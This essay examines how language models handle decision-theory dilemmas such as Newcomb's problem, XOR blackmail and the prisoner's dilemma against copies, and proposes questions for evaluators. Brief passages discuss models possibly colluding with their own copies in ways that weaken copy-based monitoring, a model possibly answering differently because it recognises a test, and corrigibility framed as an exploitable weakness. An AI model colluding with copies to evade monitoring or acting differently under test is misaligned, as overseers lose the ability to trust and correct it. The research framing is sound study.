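In 2023 Casper tried the dilemmas on GPT-4, then one of the leading models. He reported in a post, *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*, that it could fall for all of them except a couple that it failed to understand. It readily agreed to pay in XOR blackmail and fell for a version of the smoking lesion problem. It also answered emphatically that it was corrigible, meaning that it would let people switch it off or change its goals. Casper counts corrigibility as an Achilles heel because such interventions usually work against a system's current goals, but many safety researchers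 want systems to be corrigible.

The verdicts come from the earlier paper, so they assume the precommitment standard. Under that standard, the "right" answer with transparent boxes is to leave the $1,000 behind, and taking it, as both CDT and EDT recommend, counts as a mistake.

GPT-4 answered that problem correctly twice before Casper regenerated the response again and got a wrong answer. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, he needed a handful of tries to get a wrong answer. This way of testing will find a failure in almost any model that sometimes errs. A model that answers wrongly one time in five will give at least one wrong answer in three tries 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and in ten tries 89% of the time. An adversary who can keep asking might profit from such a model, but one wrong answer in three is poor evidence of the stable weakness that Casper's definition requires.

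Some of the failures had little to do with decision theory. GPT-4's wrong answer to a puzzle about two envelopes of money included the claim that 24 divided by 100 is 6. In a variant of Sleeping Beauty, it gave the halfer answer, which Casper says makes it vulnerable to a Dutch book. But in the ordinary puzzle, a halfer who follows EDT isn't vulnerable, so the answer about probability alone doesn't show that GPT-4 would accept the losing bets.

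A commenter asked how Casper could tell whether GPT-4 had fallen for a dilemma or was only producing the most probable text. "I just went by what it said," he replied, and he agreed that GPT-4 was probably better described as a predictor than as an agent. Another commenter suggested testing the model in concrete scenarios where its text selects an action. If the same output could steer a robot, predicting the wrong thing would be no different in practice from choosing it. Such a test would resolve the worry about agency, but the tester would still have to say which choice is wrong.

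### Questions with and without right answers

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues avoided that problem in their 2024 dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. The current version, DTBench, belongs to a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote.

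Of these, 407 are capability questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. They have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked. A model that answers that CDT recommends paying the termite letter writer is wrong, whether or not the homeowner ought to pay. The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether the model itself recommends one-boxing. The benchmark treats these as having no objectively correct answers and leaves them out of the score, but it records how often a model agrees with EDT as a description of the model.

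The capability questions no longer separate the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right, compared with 40% for random guessing. So when one of these models pays a blackmailer or takes both boxes, it is unlikely to be doing so because it doesn't know what the theories recommend.

The 2024 study found that models with higher capability scores tended to view EDT more favourably. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found the same pattern when it tested its recent models on the dataset. It published the results in June 2026 in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without certain safeguards. Anthropic also found that both capability and agreement with EDT rise when a model has more computing time to think about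 its answer.

Models that understand the subject better tend to favour EDT more, but this may not be because EDT is correct. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal survey of models' opinions, suggests that human raters may have rewarded one-boxing during training because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative, though it also considers that the models may have converged on the truth. In another informal test, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, jacktlab suspects that AI companies copy one another's successes and so spread a slight bias from one model to the rest. It would be hard to rule out any of these explanations from the models' answers alone. Causalists could also point out that many philosophers who understand the theories well take both boxes.

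Anthropic doesn't treat either attitude as a mistake. It is interested in how future models might deal with copies of themselves. Models that favour EDT might cooperate with each other without communicating, which could make it harder to use them to monitor their own copies, although other agents might also find it easier to cooperate with them. This standard concerns the consequences for the people who oversee the models, so a developer could worry about a decision rule that never leaves the model worse off.

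### Is it evidential or functional?

The attitude questions distinguish CDT from EDT, but FDT nearly always gives the same answers as EDT. This became an issue when Anthropic reported the correlation for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, relays Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion to look for a combination of answers specific to FDT, such as smoking in the lesion problem but taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It also notes that Opus 4.7 denies endorsing EDT when asked directly. The commentary hints that better models are moving towards some other theory, which shows up on the benchmark only as partial agreement with EDT.

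People who had worked on the dataset answered in the comments that the graph fits either interpretation. They had included few problems like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT usually deny that EDT forbids smoking in realistic versions. A few questions, including XOR blackmail, the counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker, separate ordinary EDT from updateless theories. The team tentatively plans to add more so it can measure updatelessness separately. Separating FDT from updateless EDT would be harder, because people disagree about where the two diverge.

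Emery Cooper, who checked the questions, then looked at Opus 4.7's answers. Cooper set aside 16 "confounded" questions, whose answers also depend on things other than one's decision theory. In one of these, a programmer's AI assistant notices that a program will make an agent behave more like a follower of CDT than of EDT. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but a model could give it without favouring CDT.

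That left 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. If the model were following FDT, FDT and EDT should differ on most of them. But Cooper thinks that ordinary EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer to 13. Of the other four, two separate ordinary EDT from the updateless theories, one is unclear, and one mentions EDT by name. One of the 13 resembles a smoking lesion problem in which FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. So FDT explains few of this model's departures from EDT.

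The evidence is better for Mythos 5, which mentioned FDT in most of its transcripts when it ran with the most computing time. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT and disagreed with CDT, and it always chose the answer FDT and EDT shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in ten. It therefore followed its own reading of FDT in 100 of the 102 transcripts, but only the 12 in which it thought FDT and EDT disagreed are evidence of which of the two it prefers.

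The count also relies on the model's own account of FDT, because the dataset has no expert labels for that theory. If Mythos 5 had chosen an answer first and then attributed it to FDT, the count would be the same. Because Anthropic selected transcripts in which the model discussed FDT, the count may also overstate how much the theory guides its answers elsewhere.

One published transcript shows how hard it is to infer a model's attitude from its answer. Mythos 5 was given the stock-market version of XOR blackmail. It worked out that EDT recommends paying, dismissed this as "managing the news", and refused. It argued, as a defender of FDT would, that an agent disposed to refuse gets letters only when there is a scandal. But it also recognised the problem from the literature, named Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and noted that the "expected answer" was no. Anthropic allows that the refusal may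 partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

Models also name FDT when asked which theory is correct. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note from August 2026, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each did so 100 times out of 100. This is good evidence of what they will say they believe, but as jacktlab points out, the reasons an AI gives may not be its actual reasons.

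### Playing against something similar

A test in which the model has to act measures its behaviour more directly. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They sampled each decision ten times.

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a similarity score, the models behaved very differently from one another:

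- Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even against a player it had reason to consider identical.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rose.

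The models' written reasoning helps explain the pattern. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision maker whom it couldn't influence, as a follower of CDT would. Others treated the score as the probability that both players would make the same choice, and used it to calculate an expected value, as a follower of EDT would. They mostly cooperated on the grounds that it would serve their own goal, and rarely appealed to the players' joint welfare.

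Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formal model. A player who considers changing her strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b, and will otherwise carry on as before. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If both players currently defect, switching to cooperation is worth

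b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1,

which is better than the current 0 when b is above ½. If b is 0, the model reduces to the Nash equilibrium of standard game theory, in which each player changes her strategy alone. If b is 1, the players are exact copies who always change together, and they choose whatever is best for both.

The formula gives sensible advice only if b measures how the players' choices in this game are related, but the models' responses depended little on whether it did. The benchmark behind the similarity score, such as moral dilemmas or science questions, made little difference to how much they cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that represented random noise. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 also cooperated when the instructions said that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the instructions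 described the same information as a measure of difference. EDT should recommend the same choice whether the instructions call two players 90% similar or 10% different. Cooperation in these games is therefore weak evidence that a model follows EDT consistently.

Kundu and colleagues say they measure success by whether the players reach mutually beneficial outcomes. They describe evidential reasoning about similar players as controversial, and they don't call GPT-5.4 mini irrational for defecting against its equal. The model does badly by their measure, because two copies of it would each miss the gain from cooperating, but it doesn't lose anything it already had.

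### When the training score favours one theory

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat actions that earned a high score, also applies a standard to the model's choices. Anthropic cites an argument by Alex Mallen that this training may push models towards CDT, because many training methods select for actions that *cause* a high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* tests a version of this argument on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

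In the experiment, Kimi played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with the payoffs used above. For each of 32 scenarios, the researchers generated 16 answers at a time. They graded each answer by the average points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average.

Suppose eight of the 16 answers are "cooperate" and eight are "defect". A cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so its grade is (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15, or about −0.07. A defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so its grade is (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15, or about 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. It does the same for any other mixture of answers. If all 16 cooperated, each would get 1 point, but if all 16 defected, each would get 0. The grading compares answers while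 holding the other copies' choices fixed, as CDT does, and the group ends up with fewer points.

After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi also answered more abstract questions differently. When asked which decision theory was correct, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's and only two moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes 18 times out of 20, up from zero before training. But it still never said yes when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same problem, although most people there recommend cooperating. Kimi's verdict depended on who recommended the act, so it doesn't seem to be applying a single decision rule.

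The research note explains why the grading favours CDT, and it presents the result only as a demonstration that the effect is possible. Its authors think real training is very unlikely to copy this set-up directly, and they don't know how large the effect would be in practice. One reader who prefers FDT thought FDT would probably also recommend defecting in this setting. If so, learning to defect here isn't in itself a sign of CDT, and the change in Kimi's answers to abstract questions is better evidence.

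### Reward as the score in Newcomb's problem

A different way of calculating reward favours one-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program built to test infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to choose when one can't assign probabilities to everything. For each policy, an infra-Bayesian agent works out the worst expected result across the possibilities it takes seriously, then picks the policy whose worst expected result is best.

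In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a policy of one-boxing with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The opaque box contributes 10q dollars on average, and the agent collects the extra dollar whenever she takes both boxes, so her expected reward is

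10q + (1 − p).

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this by 10(2α − 1) − 1 = 20α − 11, which is positive when α is above 0.55. At 90% accuracy, always one-boxing earns $9 and always two-boxing earns $2. The program one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, so it earned the highest available reward.

Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent picks the optimal strategy and outperforms classical decision theories. They say that they score agents by reward, but they don't defend their most important assumption, that one should compare policies the predictor has yet to read. At each step, the program selects a policy and then passes both the policy and an action to the simulated environment. The choice of policy therefore helps cause the prediction, so a follower of CDT who could choose a policy at that point would also choose one-boxing.

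The worst-case reasoning that distinguishes infra-Bayesianism doesn't seem to contribute anything here. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has none of the uncertainty the theory was built to handle, and its calculation reduces to ordinary expected value. It does well because it evaluates policies. The worst-case rule matters in the paper's other experiments, where the agent chooses between sources of reward whose odds it doesn't fully know.

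Aryal and colleagues also ran only their own infra-Bayesian agent in Newcomb's problem, and they describe in prose how followers of CDT and EDT would behave. The CDT follower takes both boxes and misses the larger reward, while the EDT follower takes one box and earns as much as the infra-Bayesian agent. They still fault the EDT follower's reasoning, saying that it misrepresents the causal structure of the problem and could lead her to choose badly in similar ones. An evidentialist would deny that this is a fault, and the equal rewards give her no reason to change her mind.

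## What should an evaluator establish before calling a decision rule a flaw?

Aryal and colleagues faulted an evidentialist for her reasoning even though she earned as much as their own agent, and Casper listed keeping a dollar as a failure. A reader could reject the standard behind either verdict. An evaluator, meaning anyone who tests a model and reports on how it decides, can respond to this in several ways.

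### Which standard to adopt

One option is Casper's precommitment standard. It suits developers, who choose a policy before anyone predicts it. It also separates cases that look alike. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a follower of CDT would eagerly sign a contract before the prediction that bound her to take one box, but would refuse a contract not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The main objection is that the verdict depends on when the commitment is made, even for developers. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers two copies of a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. A programmer who writes the code for both should make it cooperate, but if she can edit one copy after the copying, under CDT she should make that copy defect.

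An evaluator could instead count only voluntary losses and Dutch books as evidence of a flaw. The best reason to do so is Oesterheld and Conitzer's point that if a scheme pays the adversary, someone has a motive to set it up, whichever decision theory they prefer. But this standard ignores missed gains. A model would still pass if two copies of it failed to cooperate in a negotiation, even though that failure might cost their owners more than any predictor would.

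A third approach is to work out which theory the model follows and count only its departures from that theory as flaws. The evaluator then needn't decide which theory is right. If a model reasons as an evidentialist and still takes both opaque boxes, it has made a mistake by its own standard.

Casper sees no inherent reason for an advanced system to use a single coherent decision theory everywhere. Even if it does, its choices may not reveal which one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes an AI whose behaviour fits more than one causal model of the world. When something in its surroundings changes, the AI's decision can depend on which of these models it uses, and an observer can't tell that from past behaviour. At best, she can rule out a decision that is worse than some alternative on every model that fits.

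Consistency is also a poor sign of quality. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of picking whichever option comes first alphabetically, and a model that always followed it would get a perfect score for consistency. They also note that someone who switched between CDT and EDT at the right moments could outperform both, but an evaluator grading for consistency would mark some of those switches as errors.

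The standard could also depend on what the company or person deploying the model needs. This fits Sjölander's view that the right metric depends on one's perspective. A firm that places thousands of orders can reasonably ask for the lowest average cost per order. But the verdict holds only for that deployer. Sellers might welcome pricing agents that cooperate without communicating, while their customers would call it collusion. An evaluator who tests a general-purpose model before release may not know who the deployers will be.

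Lastly, an evaluator could describe what the model does and withhold the word "flaw". Sjölander warns that when nobody has defined good performance, claims that one theory beats another "risk being little more than subjective opinions". The practical objection is that somebody still has to decide whether to use the model, and that person may know much less about these problems than the evaluator does.

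The recommendation here is a judgement, not a result from the literature. An evaluator should always report the behaviour, but should call it a flaw only when they also state the standard they are applying and name the deployer whose needs justify that standard. Calling a sure loss a flaw needs less justification if the model could have avoided it, because almost any deployer would object to such a loss.

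### What does immunity to exploitation show?

Treating exploitability as a test of design assumes that nobody can exploit a well-built system. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) disputes a similar assumption about future AI. He examines an argument that advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility. According to this argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be offered a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss. Such exploitability interferes with competence, and developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent. Bales sets aside the dispute between CDT and EDT, but his objections matter to evaluators too.

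Bales points out that successful institutions can be exploitable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have consistent preferences, but the board's preferences run in a circle, so someone could charge it a fee for each swap around the circle. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards vote this way. Bales infers that exploitability does them little harm or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm, though he considers this evidence suggestive rather than decisive.

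He also sees no benefit in being immune to hypothetical exploitation. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means. If an agent has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme gives a seller the motive, but she still has to predict the buyer and get him to consider her boxes.

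An agent that is immune to money pumps can still lose money. Even if its preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, it can believe a fraudster, give in to a threat or lose money to better-informed investors. Developers working to remove circular preferences could instead spend that effort teaching the agent about the stock market. A model that fails a money-pump test may therefore manage a budget better than one that passes them all. Bales leaves open whether AI differs from people here, since an adversary with a system's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier.

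The six questions below and their order are a proposal, not an established procedure. The order matters because an unfavourable answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

### Did the model understand the problem?

A model's choice isn't evidence that it prefers any decision theory if it misread the payoffs. Before asking what it would do, the evaluator can ask it to state the outcome of every combination of choice and prediction, and to say what CDT and EDT recommend. These questions test capability, and the best recent models rarely get them wrong. But a model has more chances to misread something in a long task full of invoices and messages than in a short puzzle.

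The evaluator's own wording may be at fault. Neal points out that calling the predictor highly accurate can mean either that he is usually right over all participants, or that he is usually right about one-boxers and about two-boxers separately. Suppose 99 out of 100 participants take one box, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing every time. He is right 99% of the time, but two-boxers get the million too. In that case EDT also recommends taking both boxes, so a model that takes them hasn't rejected EDT.

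### Did it believe the stipulated predictor?

In Neal's account of the problem, participants have such strong evidence for the set-up that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken about it. These participants are human and might have seen the record of past predictions, but a model in a test usually has only the evaluator's word. Neal quotes the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who asks for a convincing explanation of how and why a rational person could hold the probabilities that such a problem requires. An evaluator could include such an explanation in the instructions.

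The evaluator can then ask the model how likely it is to get the million if it takes one box, and how likely if it takes both. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one box as long as the first figure is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher than the second. If the two figures are the same, the model doesn't believe the predictor can anticipate its choice, and EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes.

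Neal also requires that participants care only about the money they get in this one episode. A model that takes one box because it expects the evaluator to approve has a motive that the problem excludes.

### Does it answer the same way when the payoffs are real to the task?

Systems can behave differently outside a simplified test. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a program for evolving electronic circuits. The program would have produced an oscillator in simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

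With language models, even the list of permitted answers can change the result. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. It measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

- When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose one of two answers in both parts, the correlation was about 0.2.
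- When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" about the abstract values, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because the calculation then left out its weak preferences.
- When models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, many gave them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

An evaluator who offers only "pay" and "refuse" may therefore record a preference that the model barely has.

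In the dilemmas, a model still only says what it would choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) has twenty models carry out the tasks they pick. A comparable test of decision theory would have the model make or refuse a payment from a budget it needs for the rest of its work.

### Who bears the loss, the model's score or a user's money?

Whether a payment is a loss depends on what the agent wanted when it paid. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent may have wanted a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. If so, each penny bought what it wanted at the time, even though the trades look like a money pump.

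In a test, the evaluator can stipulate what the agent wants. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates an online market in which buyer agents can lose points but nobody loses money. Each buyer receives a formula for its utility, the quality of the product minus the price. The instructions attach the comment "cheated!" to the outcome of buying a low-quality product at the high-quality price.

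When a model spends a user's money, the user bears any loss and the model may bear none, so the evaluator needs to find out what the user wants. A user who would happily pay a small sum for peace of mind may not consider the payment a loss.

### Does the verdict survive a change of standard?

The evaluator can apply each standard in turn and see which verdicts change. If a model pays to cancel the sale in the two-day version of the Adversarial Offer, her verdict stays the same whichever formula or date she uses. If the model takes both of Newcomb's boxes, her verdict depends on the standard, so she has to name the one she used.

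An evaluator should also vary the numbers in the problem. In Mechanical Blackmail, for example, what FDT recommends depends on the blackmailer's error rate, so a model that refuses at one error rate and pays at another may be following a single rule correctly.

### Would the repair expose the model to a different loss?

An evaluator who calls a decision rule a flaw invites someone to fix it. If a developer retrains an evidentialist model to follow CDT because it paid in response to an XOR Blackmail letter, the model will ignore such letters but will buy a box in the Adversarial Offer, at an expected loss.

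It will also still pay in Mechanical Blackmail and in a similar case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where a researcher releases a computer virus and demands $100 million from an AI trading agent to stop the virus. An updateless agent would refuse, but it would also give $100 to an honest counterfactual mugger.

Changing the instructions instead of retraining the model may not work either. Mahajan and colleagues gave models their own stated rankings of the 16 values as instructions before the dilemmas. The results were inconsistent, and many models' choices matched their rankings less closely than before. An evaluator should therefore repeat her tests after any repair, including those the model originally passed.

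### A purchasing agent pays the letter

The company, the letter and the test results in this example are fictional, and the analysis is part of the same proposal as the questions. An AI agent buys components for a manufacturer. One batch in 50 is defective, and each defective batch costs the company $50,000. After placing an order, the agent receives a letter from an inspector who knows whether the batch is defective and has predicted whether the agent will pay him $2,000. He follows the rule from XOR blackmail. He writes only if the batch is sound and the agent will pay, or the batch is defective and the agent will refuse. Paying him doesn't improve the batch. The agent pays in 46 of 50 trials, and the evaluator writes:

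> The purchasing agent has a flaw in its decision rule. It is exploitable, because it pays blackmailers.

A manager who reads this might think the agent gives in to threats, although the letter contains none. She also can't tell whether the problem is the agent's decision theory or its trust in strangers. So the evaluator goes through the questions.

The agent correctly says which combinations of batch and response would lead to a letter. To check that the agent is responding to the prediction, the evaluator tries a second letter, in which the inspector guessed the agent's response by tossing a fair coin. The chance of a defect is then 2% whether the agent pays or refuses, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. The agent pays in only 2 of 50 trials with this letter. If it had paid as often as before, the more likely explanation would be that it is easily swayed by what sellers write.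 *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which studies sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites an experiment in which altered prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text shifted agents' choices substantially and predictably.

The test's instructions state that the inspector is honest, but an agent handling a real inbox would have to judge that for itself. Suppose half of these inspectors are genuine and half are frauds who write about every order. The table shows the letters that 10,000 orders would produce.

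| The agent's policy | Letters from genuine inspectors | Letters from frauds | Share of letters about defective batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100, all about defective batches | 5,000, of which 100 are about defective batches | 3.9% |
| Pay | 4,900, all about sound batches | 5,000, of which 100 are about defective batches | 1.0% |

Refusing is evidence of a defect, but it raises the probability of one by only 2.9 percentage points. That adds about $1,460 to the expected damage, less than the $2,000 demand, so even EDT recommends refusing. With these figures, EDT recommends paying only if at least about 60% of the inspectors are genuine. Evidentialists would agree that the agent had made a mistake if it paid senders it had no reason to trust.

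Next, the evaluator gives the agent a working payment tool and a test account that holds its budget for the quarter. The agent pays 44 times out of 50, so it does more than say it would pay.

In real use, the company would bear the loss. If the inspector applied his rule to every order, a policy of paying would cost an average of 0.98 × $2,000 + 0.02 × $50,000 = $2,960 per order, while a policy of refusing would cost 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. The inspector would collect an average of $1,960 per order from a company that pays, so he has the incentive that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe. If anyone can buy access to the underlying model, he could also show the letter to a copy and see how it responds. His harder task is to find out about defects before the company does.

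As with the termite letter, whether paying is a mistake depends on the standard. It is a mistake by average cost over all orders, by CDT's calculation after the letter arrives, and by the precommitment standard if the agent commits before the letter arrives. It isn't a mistake by the strict test of an avoidable sure loss, or by EDT's calculation after the letter arrives if the inspector is reliable. The evaluator chooses average cost because the company has said it wants to spend as little as possible over the year.

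She advises against retraining the agent to follow CDT, which could make it vulnerable to other offers. Instead, she adds a rule that the agent must forward unsolicited demands for money to an employee, who refuses to pay for letters like this one. The agent forwards the letter in all 50 new trials. The rule may delay the payment of some genuine inspection fees. Her revised finding reads:

In 46 of 50 trials, the agent paid $2,000 to an inspector whom its instructions described as honest and always right. It understood when he would send a demand, and it paid only twice in 50 trials in which he guessed its response by tossing a coin. We call paying a flaw because the company wants the lowest average cost over all its orders. If 2% of batches are defective and the inspector applies his rule to every order, paying costs $1,960 more per order than refusing. CDT also recommends refusing, but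 EDT recommends paying once a letter from a reliable inspector has arrived. We know of no real letters of this kind. The agent stopped paying when we told it to forward such demands to an employee, who refuses them. We have not tested whether this rule leads to other losses.

An evidentialist could still object to the word "flaw" in this version, but she could accept the rest of the finding, including the $1,960.
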